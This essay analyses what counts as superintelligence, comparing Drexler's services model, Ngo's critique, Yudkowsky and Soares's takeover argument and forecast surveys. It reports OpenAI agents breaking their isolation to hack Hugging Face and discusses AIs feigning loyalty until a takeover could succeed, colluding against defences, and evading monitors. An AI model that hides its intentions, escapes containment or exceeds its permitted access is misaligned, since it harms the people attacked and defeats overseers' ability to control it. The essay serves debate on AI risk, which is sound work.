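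Drexler thinks the usual definitions of superintelligence obscure this possibility because they confuse learning with competence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for what the expert can already do. In people the two go together, but an AI company can sell a trained model that no longer learns. Neither the company's research operation, which has an open-ended ability to produce new skills, nor the product, which has only the skills it came with, is the all-round mind that people tend to picture.

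His argument about AI research is short:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up every human task, a little at a time.
2. The parts of AI research that nobody has automated yet are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all of AI research.

Unlike Good's argument, this one does not start from a machine that surpasses everyone at everything. Chip design, benchmark design and the search for better training methods are separate jobs, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. AI technology could improve itself without any system rewriting its own code. The conclusion follows from the premises, but it leaves open how fast the improvement would be, and the first premise assumes that AI can eventually do every human task.

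Drexler also denies that a system made of many agents must behave like one big agent. An old voting puzzle illustrates why. Suppose three AI advisers rank three plans. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The group has no consistent ranking even though each adviser does, so nobody can describe it as pursuing a single goal. However, this shows only that a group can lack a goal. If the owner gives one adviser the final say, the group's choices become consistent again.

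In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) described the services model as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", meaning that it was mainly a forecast but also advice. In his report, he warns that services could strengthen criminals and make dangerous agents easier to build. But he expects powerful services to come first, so people could use some of them for security before such agents appeared.

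### Why people might build one agent anyway

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discussed the model with Drexler several times and remained sceptical. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he agrees that AI services will probably be able to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system can do everything. He doubts that the services will stay bounded or be able to compete with a unified agent in the long run. He argues that it is hard to make each service safe if they are powerful, and hard to combine them into something as good as one agent if they are weak.

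Ngo gives writing his own post as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote, and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He could not see how separate services for understanding ideas, writing essays and doing AI safety research would divide that work. A single AI could still have specialised parts, but training would probably produce better parts than human designers could specify. Calling those parts "services" would then mean little, since one could equally call each lobe of a human brain a service.

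People also use much the same abilities in most of their work. A lawyer and a hospital manager both have to read, plan and judge what other people want. Ngo argues that if many services need these abilities, it would be cheaper to build them once, in a single system that learns new tasks quickly.

Ngo expects economic pressure to turn even a collection of services into something like an agent. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategy or another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive. It might then connect the services and give them an unlimited goal, such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

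However, Drexler argues in his report that the pressure to hand over strategic decisions is weak. In trading or aerial combat, waiting for human approval may mean losing, but strategic decisions allow more time, and people can assess an AI's advice before acting on it. This is plausible for a merger or a declaration of war, but less so for a retailer that adjusts a million prices every day, because its strategy largely consists of small decisions that no person reviews.

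Other critics point out that some buyers want the autonomous agents Drexler considers unnecessary. An investor might pay a great deal for an agent that earns money without supervision. A general who fears that the enemy will automate more of its army has a reason to automate too. Drexler's main answer is that services could do the same work with less risk, but this will not persuade a buyer who would pay extra to avoid supervising them.

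Ngo also argues, with less confidence, that safety researchers should concentrate on unified agents even if services arrive first. He thinks agents are much more likely to cause a catastrophe, so reducing their risk by a small fraction could do more good than reducing the risk from services by a large one. For example, cutting a 50% risk from agents by a tenth removes five percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk from services by nine-tenths removes four and a half. The comparison depends on the numbers chosen. If the risk from agents were 40%, the work on services would do slightly more good.

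### What developers have built since 2019

Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Companies instead trained large general-purpose models that can translate, program and draft contracts using the same weights. Ngo was closer to the truth on this point. Drexler responded that a general model can still fill a narrow role if a developer gives it suitable instructions or further training. A "service" is then a job that a model does, and one model may do thousands of them. He conceded that such models weakened his argument that an all-round agent would be harder to build than a set of services. He also conceded that people would probably build such agents.

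His later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, still maintains that intelligence is "a resource, not an entity". It observes that developers increasingly combine several models and tools, and describes how an organisation could use superintelligent AI in the same way. Several AIs would propose plans and others would criticise them. People would choose a plan, and specialised systems would carry out its parts within fixed budgets while others monitored the results. Human organisations already work like this, and have sent spacecraft to the Moon although no single person understood everything involved.

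Drexler's claim about AI research has held up better than his claim about specialised systems. Reproducing a published result is one bounded research task. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded at it about 20% of the time in 2024, on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, and had nearly mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. By August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised, and it did none of the measured work entirely by itself.

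The research also seems to be getting faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate was very uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR cautiously attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Anthropic redacted much of the analysis, so outsiders cannot fully check it.

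This is close to what Drexler described, since the improvement comes from a whole research operation rather than a machine rewriting itself. But the same figures also support Ngo's prediction that companies would reduce human involvement in the work to make it more efficient. Within six months, Anthropic's staff went from closely directing almost all of the work to supervising AI that led a quarter of it.

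Only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, which fits neither account especially well. Drexler's safety arguments rely on many different AIs that compete with and check one another. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic introduction to his work, lists this concentration among the important topics he says little about.

### Counting 30,000 agents

About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. They could count as 30,000 AI systems, one, or some number in between, depending on which of at least five possible criteria we use to decide whether two agents are part of the same system.

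The last column of the table is an invented case that makes the differences easier to see. In it, the agents run three different models and work on 500 projects in teams of ten. Members of a team depend on one another but not on other teams.

| What makes agents one system | Anthropic's agents in August 2026 | Total in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | As many systems as there were models in use | 3 |
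| Same running process | About 30,000 at any one time | 30,000 |
| Shared goal | One, or as many as there were projects | 500 |
| Shared operator | One | 1 |
| Joint performance | As many as there were interdependent teams | 3,000 |

**Same weights.** By this criterion, the agents were one system if they all ran the same version of Claude, but news reports of Anthropic's figure do not break it down by model. The criterion suits a security officer, because a thief who copies the weights can run as many agents as his computers can handle. It is a poor guide to how much the agents can get done, since one agent and 30,000 would count the same.

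If we count by **running process**, each agent at work is a separate system. The total depends on the period counted, because agents finish and new ones start. If the average agent ran for six hours, about 3.7 million worked at Anthropic in August. An engineer might also count the running copies of the model, which would give a lower total because one copy can handle requests from many agents at once.

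**Shared goal.** All the agents were helping to develop AI, so they count as one system if their goal is described broadly. If it is described more narrowly, such as fixing a particular bug, they might count as thousands. Sharing a goal is also not enough to make agents one system. Two rival laboratories may want to prove the same theorem, but nobody would call their AIs one system for that reason. Agents on the same team may also have opposed aims, as when one proposes a design and another looks for faults in it.

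The agents count as one system if the criterion is a **shared operator**, because Anthropic ran them all. A court might prefer this criterion when deciding who pays for damage. But it would also count a company's chess program and spam filter as one system, and it makes all of the company's AI a single candidate for superintelligence.

**Joint performance.** On this view, agents form one system if they achieve together what they could not achieve separately. An engineer could test this by cutting the connections between them. This would barely change the output of a thousand agents each checking a different file, but it would stop a thousand agents from designing a chip together. The same agents could therefore go from being a thousand systems to being one when their task changes.

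Joint performance seems the best of the five for deciding whether something is superintelligent, because the definitions concern what a system can do. Counting each running process as a separate system would leave out what the DeepMind paper's million copies of an AGI achieve as a group.

Under the joint-performance criterion, however, the group being judged may include people. Claude did none of Anthropic's research entirely by itself, so the group building the next Claude includes the company's employees. If that group outperformed every other research organisation in the world, one could not simply say that an AI had done it, because the group would still be partly human. The employees would matter less only gradually, as Claude led more of the work.

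Operators also do not fully control how many systems they have. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after it found that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated from one another, but METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 had joined the attack. Those 700 agents worked as one system in the attack.

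### The same model a month later

Whether a system today is the same one as last month also depends on which of these criteria is used. Companies save and release successive versions of a model, called checkpoints, often under a single name. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in a simulated attack on a computer network. The earlier one completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10.

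The claim that Mythos Preview can usually complete the attack was therefore false of the earlier checkpoint and apparently true of the later one. If a law had set its limit at success in half of all attempts, the model would have gone from legal to illegal under the same name. But AISI's results alone do not establish that the later checkpoint was better, because ten attempts are very few. If both checkpoints succeeded 45% of the time in the long run, their results would still differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. Testing a model against a legal limit would take many more attempts.

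The two checkpoints are different systems if we judge by weights, and a safety test of one is only indirect evidence about the other. Drexler therefore sees fixed versions as an advantage, because a released version can stay unchanged and customers then get the same software that testers examined. A system that kept rewriting itself would not offer that assurance. Memory in the harness weakens this contrast, because an agent with frozen weights can still behave differently after it reads its notes from last week.

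A system can outlast its weights by the other criteria. Suppose an agent team spends three months designing a chip, and the company replaces the underlying model twice. Counting by weights gives three successive systems, but counting by goal and operator gives one, much as a research institute remains the same institute when its staff changes. If the team's work became superhuman in the third month, someone could date the first superintelligence to the third model's release or say that the team became superintelligent after three months of work, and either description would fit the events.

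### A country of geniuses, or one AI in charge

Some descriptions of very powerful AI are plural. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, uses the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" for millions of copies of one model, which could work on unrelated tasks or cooperate as people do. The datacentre contains millions of systems if each running copy counts separately, but only one if copies with the same weights and operator count together. The phrase also suggests that a single copy shouldn't be compared with humanity, since a country's abilities aren't limited to those of its cleverest citizen.

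Another contrast, sometimes described as AI monotheism against AI polytheism, concerns power. A single AI could control everything, which would make it a singleton in Bostrom's sense, or many AIs of roughly equal power could compete and cooperate for a long time. This is separate from the number of copies, since Amodei's country could rule the world or be one of a dozen such countries run by different companies.

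Present conditions give some reason to expect many systems rather than one. If training a successor takes three to six months, a company with a six-month lead can complete only one or two rounds of improvement before its closest rival reaches the same starting point. The leader might be able to defeat any one rival, but the rivals can foresee this and join forces against it. But a leader that sabotaged its competitors' computers could win without improving much further, and future AIs may learn new skills without months of retraining.

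The two cases pose different safety problems. If one AI is going to take control, its goals matter more than anything else, and its developers have to get them right beforehand because they will have no chance to learn from a failure. A safety researcher who expects this future has good reason to study a single agent and its motives.

If there are many AIs of similar power, people can learn from the first one that goes wrong, and the others can help to contain it, provided that defence is not much harder than attack. But no company can guarantee safety by perfecting its own AI. Competition may also favour AIs that devote no resources to human interests, so even well-behaved ones could be outcompeted or change over time. Laws, defences against attack and the conditions under which AIs compete would matter more than the design of any one AI.

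These two aims can conflict. Good computer security at every laboratory makes it harder for a dangerous AI to seize control, but also harder for a safe AI to stop dangerous rivals. Measures that guard against a bad singleton therefore make a world of many AIs more likely, whether or not that world is safer.

The first concern with Amodei's country of geniuses is the model's weights, because every copy shares their faults. If three independent reviewers each miss a certain flaw one time in ten, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. If the reviewers are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three may miss it one time in ten, and adding more copies will not help. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* relies on competitors and critics with different training to prevent AIs from colluding, and a country of identical geniuses lacks that protection. It also matters who gives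 the country its orders, since a perfectly obedient population would be dangerous under a bad government.

With a collection of services, safety depends largely on how people connect the services and what they use them for. Services that are harmless on their own can cause harm together, so somebody has to monitor the combination. Anthropic already does some of this with its own agents. Mint reports that a monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system looks for problems that develop gradually across several agents. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person.

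## "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and what "it" is

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building a superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. They think none of the safeguards developers now propose would work against one. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. Their definitions and their argument imply different thresholds for what counts as "it", although the title suggests a single thing.

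### What the authors mean by "it"

*Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), part of the book's online supplement, defines superhuman AI and superintelligent AI. Superhuman AI has whatever general ability separates humans from chimpanzees, and is clearly better overall than the smartest individual humans at solving problems and working out what is true. It might be only slightly better, and the best humans might still do better at a few tasks. Superintelligent AI far exceeds human intelligence. The supplement assumes that neither individuals nor real-world groups of people could compete with it in any practically important domain.

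That definition covers whom the AI must beat, at which tasks and by how much, but not what counts as one system. On whether there is a first such system, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that computer chess didn't reach human level on an exact day, although it clearly had by the time computers could easily beat the world champion.

When *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares an AI with real-world groups, it probably means groups that have no AI of that level. Real-world groups now have AI of their own, so taking the comparison literally has an odd consequence. Suppose two rival companies own equally good AIs. Each company's staff could use their AI to compete with the other's, so neither AI would be superintelligent. Either would become superintelligent, with no change to its software, if the rival's data centres were destroyed.

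The book mostly uses "superhuman" and "superintelligent" interchangeably. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) accordingly presents the book's warning as one about superhuman AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* takes "it" to be superintelligence, but describes that as an AI "smarter and more capable than humans", which is closer to the book's weaker term, "superhuman".

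The authors say the difference matters mainly in the second part of the book, which tells the story of an AI that takes over the world. That AI starts out only slightly smarter than people. The supplement calls superintelligence "plausibly overkill", since an AI may not need to be that smart to cause human extinction. The title therefore warns about any AI that could kill everyone, which by the authors' account might not be a superintelligence.

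### The argument in seven steps

The supplement states the early steps of the argument, and Clara Collier's critical review, *More Was Possible* (2025), describes most of the others:

1. AI will probably acquire whatever it is that lets humans, but not chimpanzees, build rockets and cities.
2. AI will then surpass humans.
3. Powerful AIs will probably have goals of their own and pursue them stubbornly, because doing so is useful for a wide range of tasks.
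4. Developers grow AIs through training and cannot write in the goals they want, so the goals will be strange ones.
5. A world full of flourishing people is not the most efficient way to achieve strange goals, so an AI with the power to replace that world will do so.
6. Developers can learn from their failures only while AI is too weak to kill everyone, so their safety methods have to work the first time on AI that is strong enough.
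7. With present methods and understanding, they won't.

Steps 3 and 4 could be true of an AI at almost any level. Step 1 needs an AI with roughly human generality, step 2 needs one that has surpassed the best humans, and steps 5, 6 and 7 need one that could defeat humanity. An AI could meet either of the last two requirements first. If it could outdo every scientist alive but its owner could still switch it off, it would meet the requirement for step 2 but not for step 6. An AI that was mediocre at most things but brilliant at designing viruses might be able to kill everyone before it surpassed people overall.

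Collier objects that Yudkowsky reached the conclusion of step 4 before the evidence for it existed. In 2006 he already expected AIs to have alien goals, but he assumed then that programmers would write AIs by hand. She adds that developers now train AIs on human writing, and that the AIs' misbehaviour so far has had familiar motives. Chatbots flatter their users, for example, because flattery keeps people coming back. In *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI answers that companies suppress such behaviour without understanding its causes, so it can return when a user switches to another language, such as Portuguese. Neither point settles what a much more capable AI would want. Familiar misbehaviour is some evidence against alien goals, but today's AIs have few chances to act on any goals that their makers haven't seen.

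### Before and After

The book calls the two sides of the line in step 6 "Before" and "After". A comment on *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines Before as the period when people can observe their failures and learn from them, and After as the period when "failure kills the observer".

Yudkowsky returns to the claim in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). He starts to describe the danger as an AI smart enough to kill you, then rewords it as enough machine capability in the world to kill you if something goes wrong. The second wording applies to a thousand AIs as well as to one. It also means that step 6 does not depend on any definition of superintelligence, because the threshold is now set by what the world's AIs could do together.

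He gives two main reasons why success Before might not carry over. One is that tests never quite reproduce the real conditions. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could test the probe in a vacuum chamber on Earth, but they couldn't reproduce eleven months of zero gravity. They also understood the physics of the probe far better than anyone understands what happens inside a large language model.

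The other reason is that an AI can know which side of the line it is on, so an untrustworthy one could behave well until it crosses. Bensinger illustrates this with a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. The general will eventually have enough soldiers, but every test of his loyalty before then takes place while a coup would fail, and a disloyal general who knew that would pass them all.

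Developers might hope to correct an AI's faults once it is running. Yudkowsky compares this with NASA's design for the Viking 1 lander, which could accept software updates from Earth. In November 1982, an update meant to preserve the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so no later update could reach the lander. Unlike the lander, a powerful AI might also have a reason to make the correction fail.

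These examples don't establish step 7. Yudkowsky acknowledges that engineers who get only one try at a space probe succeed more often than not. Having one try makes failure final, but the likelihood of failure depends on how well people understand what they are building. One reader of his post observed that saying AI safety could be incredibly hard is much less extreme than the position he seems to hold. Step 7 has to rest on the claim that AI developers understand their systems very poorly. That is plausible today, but it depends on the state of the science, which could change.

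### Would the lessons carry over?

Collier thinks the one-try claim depends on a fast takeoff, a rapid jump from subhuman to superhuman ability. If progress is continuous, even if fairly quick, she writes, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". She reports that Yudkowsky denies that his argument depends on a jump, and she disagrees. She also says that a fast takeoff plays a major role in the book's takeover story. Bensinger describes the same story as a slow takeoff, in which AI stops improving at around human level. The supplement gives him some support, since it says the AI in the story starts out only slightly smarter than people.

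The argument doesn't need a sudden jump in ability, and the supplement leaves room for both gradual and sudden progress. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?* allows that present techniques might lead to AIs that build slightly smarter AIs, which eventually build a superintelligence. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* suggests that progress may be choppy, because one last missing ability, such as long-term memory, could make all the others much more useful.

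Continuous progress does help with some safety problems. Suppose an AI's misunderstanding of instructions gets slightly worse with each version. If the last harmless version is almost identical to the first dangerous one, testing the harmless version reveals nearly everything about the dangerous one. But small steps don't help in the same way with a fault that depends on opportunity. The general may behave quite differently once he has enough soldiers, even though he is the same man he was the day before.

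Several researchers expect even faults of that kind to show up early. According to readers of Yudkowsky's post, Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, has argued that AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, thinks developers might catch AIs in failed attempts to take over and learn from those attempts. This is a good reason to expect warnings, because an AI would have to judge its own strength correctly to wait for the right moment, and a weaker AI is more likely to misjudge it. Bensinger replies that detecting a problem doesn't fix it. If the ruler could read the general's mind and trained him to stop thinking about a coup, the training would still have to hold once a coup could succeed.

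Faster AI progress also makes a warning less useful. William MacAskill, a philosopher who reviewed the book unfavourably, is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares but still expects rapid progress. In his answer to Bensinger, he guesses that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years' worth of progress will happen in a single year, and he puts a 10–20% chance on a much larger acceleration. Even at the slower of these rates, if researchers needed six months to understand a failure, AI would make 18 to 30 months' worth of progress in that time, and developers would already have replaced the system that failed.

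Collier says that Yudkowsky and Soares implicitly assume that studying current AIs can teach us nothing about a superintelligence. Bensinger calls this a common misreading, because MIRI regards current work as "insufficient, not irrelevant". MacAskill accepts the correction and asks how anyone can be so confident that the work is insufficient, even if researchers had help from roughly human-level AI and gained extra time. Another reader asks in return why anyone should be confident that it will be enough.

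Which side has to provide the evidence depends on the claim. Claiming that everyone dies requires confidence that the work will fail, while claiming that companies should not go ahead requires only serious doubt that it will succeed. Bensinger compares a 10% chance of disaster to putting one's family on a plane with the same chance of crashing. MacAskill replies that the book doesn't argue for a 10% chance of ruin. He puts the existential risk from AI at 1–10% and would respond with many smaller measures, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz mostly agrees with the book but would put "probably" before "dies". According to Collier, Mowshowitz and the blogger Scott Alexander both recommend the book to general readers, though they are much less certain of its main premise.

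People also disagree about whether a failure After would be fatal. MacAskill thinks current AIs are imperfectly aligned, meaning that their goals don't quite match what people want, but not catastrophically misaligned. He adds that even a powerful AI with bad goals might be too risk-averse to attempt a takeover. Bensinger answers that seizing control may become the safer choice for the AI, for instance if people might otherwise build a rival that threatened it. One reader of Yudkowsky's post distinguishes an AI that schemes to gain power from one that merely games its tests or pursues its task clumsily. If most failures are of the second kind, people could survive a failure After the line and try again.

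### One try, or one after another

Other readers questioned what happens only once. One pointed out that a war gives both sides a single try, and that one of them usually wins. To survive an AI's takeover attempt, humanity has to make fewer mistakes than the AI, which may also be on its first try. But the same reader doubted that the two sides are in the same position, because a failed takeover would probably not prevent later attempts by the AI's successors, whereas humanity could not try again after losing.

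People may also face a series of critical tries. A reader gave the example of an asteroid that governments detect ten years ahead and deflect with nuclear weapons. That success doesn't guarantee that they could deflect an equally big asteroid detected only six months ahead, and a later one might be too big for all the world's nuclear weapons to deflect. Similarly, a company that survived the first AI able to defeat humanity would presumably go on to build a more capable one.

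In a long series, small risks add up. If each new system independently has a 1% chance of killing everyone, the chance that at least one of the first hundred does so is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The risk can fall with every system and still be too high overall. Suppose the nth system has a risk of 1/(n + 1), so that the risks are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of surviving the first N systems is

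1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × N/(N + 1) = 1/(N + 1)

which gets as close to zero as one likes. If the risks are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving never falls below one half. Long-term survival therefore depends on how quickly safety improves from one system to the next, or on people stopping.

If an AI system kills everyone, it might not be the first one that could have. Surviving the first such system would therefore not mean the danger is over, though researchers reasonably focus on the first critical try because they have to get past it before they can worry about the second.

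### Power that people can withhold

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI is approaching a threshold on a scale of intelligence, arguing that no single such scale exists. In their view, what matters is power, which people can withhold from an AI however capable it is. A bank, for example, could let an AI study every account without letting it transfer any money.

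*Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, part of the book's supplement, answers the objection about scales. It imagines a brother who composes better music than his sister, while she writes better novels. Neither is obviously smarter. But if he were better at one thing and she were better at two thousand, it says, it would be silly to insist that nobody could compare them. It adds that the argument doesn't require giving ChatGPT, humans and fruit flies exact places on a scale, only the claim that AIs will surpass people at skills of immense practical importance.

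That seems right, but it concedes a lot to Narayanan and Kapoor. If the danger comes from particular skills, such as hacking, persuasion and weapons design, then the two thousand other skills don't matter to the argument. It has to show that AI will become good enough at the dangerous ones to defeat people trying to stop it.

The more important disagreement is whether people can withhold power from AI. Bensinger recalls that people spent years debating whether a superintelligence could escape from an isolated computer, and that companies then hurried to connect their strongest AIs to the internet. The attack on Hugging Face also supports him, since OpenAI had meant to keep the agents that carried it out isolated from one another. But OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards. Nobody had died, and people withdrew some of the AI's opportunities once they saw what it had done with them,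 as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope.

The ruler in Bensinger's story also has the kind of control that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. He hands over the soldiers himself and can stop on any day. But he doesn't know how many soldiers a coup takes, and he may be afraid to stop if other rulers are giving their generals soldiers too. An AI might also gain power that nobody gave it, by stealing passwords or persuading an employee to help.

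*There Is No IQ for AI* agrees that nobody can measure AI on a single scale of intelligence, but finds this alarming. People who imagine such a scale feel free to wait, because they expect to reach a natural point at which everyone will say "that's too much". Without a scale, AI could become dangerous while experts were still arguing about how smart it was. The lack of a single scale therefore weakens the idea that AI must cross a single line, but it also leaves people without a way to tell how close they are to danger.

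### Weak and strong senses of the word

People who argue about the book often mean different things by "superintelligence". In the weak sense, it means an AI somewhat better than people at most tasks. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, for instance, is about the stage when AI becomes slightly better than people at nearly all economically valuable work. In the strong sense, it means an AI so far beyond humanity that all of us together could not outwit it.

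One writer who shares much of the book's worry proposes calling the strong kind "overwhelming superintelligence". The writer thinks people will inevitably use "superintelligence" for the AIs they most want to discuss, which are fairly general, fairly capable and fairly well behaved. Correcting them would be futile, and a clumsier phrase is safer because nobody will want to use it in advertising. In the writer's view, people might be able to build a moderate superintelligence without everyone dying, but an overwhelming one would probably kill everyone unless its makers got its goals almost exactly right.

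Without some such distinction, two people can seem to contradict each other when both are right. One says that a careful company could build superintelligence and keep it under control, and has in mind an AI slightly better than the company's own engineers. The other says that nobody could control a superintelligence, and has in mind an AI that could outmanoeuvre every government on Earth. Bad arguments also become easier to miss:

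1. Companies will build superintelligence within three years.
2. Superintelligence would kill everyone.
3. So companies will kill everyone within three years.

If the first premise uses the weak sense and the second uses the strong one, the conclusion doesn't follow. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and declare the book refuted because an AI beats most professionals and we are all still alive. The book does little to prevent either mistake because it mostly uses its two terms interchangeably.

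One commenter objected that the proposal was unnecessary, since Bostrom's definition of "superintelligence" already requires an AI to greatly exceed humans in virtually all domains. A second agreed that "super" suggests a different category, as Superman isn't just slightly stronger than the strongest man, but thought that marketing was weakening this meaning and that a separate term was needed. Another objection was that "overwhelming" doesn't describe an AI's intelligence. Whether an AI overwhelms us also depends on our defenses, and an AI might overwhelm us without being smarter than humanity. A critic who made this point also wanted to distinguish AIs that people cannot control from AIs that could build an uncontrollable successor, because people can still contain the second kind by denying it the necessary computers. Another suggested term, "takeover-capable AI", names the danger directly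 and doesn't require any particular level of intelligence.

The new term also leaves open what counts as one system. Its author worries separately about many moderate superintelligences that nobody would fear individually. They might gradually steer events to gain more power, or eventually build an overwhelming superintelligence. One respondent argued that the more AIs can coordinate, the more people should treat them as a single system. The most cautious estimate of the risk would then compare all the world's machine intelligence with only the human intelligence that people could bring together in response.

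### Capability against defences

Suppose the line depends on the world's defences as well as on AI, and companies build four systems, A, B, C and D, one after another. Each system's capability score measures how strong an attack it could make, and the defence score measures how strong an attack the world could withstand. Defences include computer security, monitoring, vaccines, police and any other AIs that would help. A system could prevail if its capability score is higher than the defence score.

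| System | Capability | Defences that never improve | Could it prevail? | Defences that improve | Could it prevail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | No | 45 | No |
| B | 55 | 60 | No | 60 | No |
| C | 70 | 60 | Yes | 75 | No |
| D | 90 | 60 | Yes | 95 | No |

If defences stay at 60, C is the first AI able to overpower humanity. The phrase picks out exactly one system, as a definite description should, even though capability rises through several intermediate systems and C is nothing like a god. If defences improve from 45 to 95, none of the same four systems fits the phrase.

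Other changes to the world would give the phrase a different referent:

- If defences fell to 50 before anyone built C, perhaps because governments had handed their power grids to AIs that nobody checked, B would be the first AI able to prevail. Nobody would have changed a line of its code.
- If A and B could join forces and make an attack of strength 65, the pair could prevail against defences of 60 before C existed, and no single machine would have been the first.
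- If 20 of the 75 points of defence against C came from A and B, and they sided with C, the remaining defences of 55 would not be enough.

The last case resembles Yudkowsky's answer to people who expect rival superintelligences to keep one another in check. He argues that if nobody knows how to align any of them, they can negotiate a bargain that suits them all, and none will have a reason to insist on sparing the Earth. This is a serious objection to defences that consist of untrustworthy AIs. It has less force if at least one of the powerful AIs cares about people, since that AI could in effect represent them in the negotiations, or if most of the defences don't depend on AI.

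In practice, nobody knows the scores. If the best estimate of the world's defences is 60 but the true value could be anywhere from 50 to 70, the first system able to prevail might be B, C or D. A company that had just finished B could not tell whether B was already able to prevail. Testing B's behaviour might not help, because B could be waiting to attack. But B would be just as uncertain about the world's defences, and might attack too soon.

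Much of the book's argument holds despite the example. Once defences fall behind, some system or group of systems will be the first that could win, and safety methods have to work on it without a trial run. This is true whether progress is fast or slow, and whether or not anyone would call the system superintelligent. Collier is therefore wrong to think that continuous progress by itself guarantees a second chance.

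But the example also shows that the critical try is not inevitable. Whether AI could defeat us depends only partly on how capable it becomes, because it also depends on how people protect themselves and which rival AIs exist. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" would have to become something like "if anyone builds AI that is stronger than the world's defences and has the wrong goals, everyone dies". This version is much easier to believe, but it no longer implies that building a system with a capability of 90 is fatal. Getting from it to the book's conclusion requires evidence that defences will not keep up.

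Yudkowsky would reply that a plan to improve defences doesn't remove the danger, just as putting wings on an aeroplane doesn't repeal gravity. The example partly supports him. Even with improving defences, the world is only five points ahead at each stage. If there were a 10% chance each time that someone had overestimated the defences by more than five points, the chance of at least one such mistake over four systems would be about 34%. People could make mistakes less dangerous by strengthening their defences before building the next system, which would give them a larger margin.

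*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares AI companies to climbers on a ladder in the dark. Every rung brings five times as much money, except that the top one kills everyone, and nobody knows where the ladder ends. If the danger depends on defences, the fatal rung can move. Better security would raise it, and handing more of the world's infrastructure to AI could lower it to one that a company has already reached.

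## Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive

People would probably disagree about when superintelligence had arrived, which would make a forecast of it hard to check. Forecasters therefore usually ask about events that are easier to recognise, such as the automation of every job, success on a fixed set of tests, or a majority opinion among experts. Their dates range from 2027 into the next century, partly because they are forecasting different events.

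### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In the October 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They gave random groups of respondents different versions of the questions to test how much wording affected the answers.

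One group of 1,714 respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group of 774 estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that people could build machines to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service. Neither requires machines to outperform people by a wide margin, so a machine could meet them without being superintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

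The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047 and a 50% chance of every occupation being fully automated by 2116. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a similar gap in the answers of 352 researchers surveyed in 2016, and every round since has shown one too.

| Survey | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
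| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

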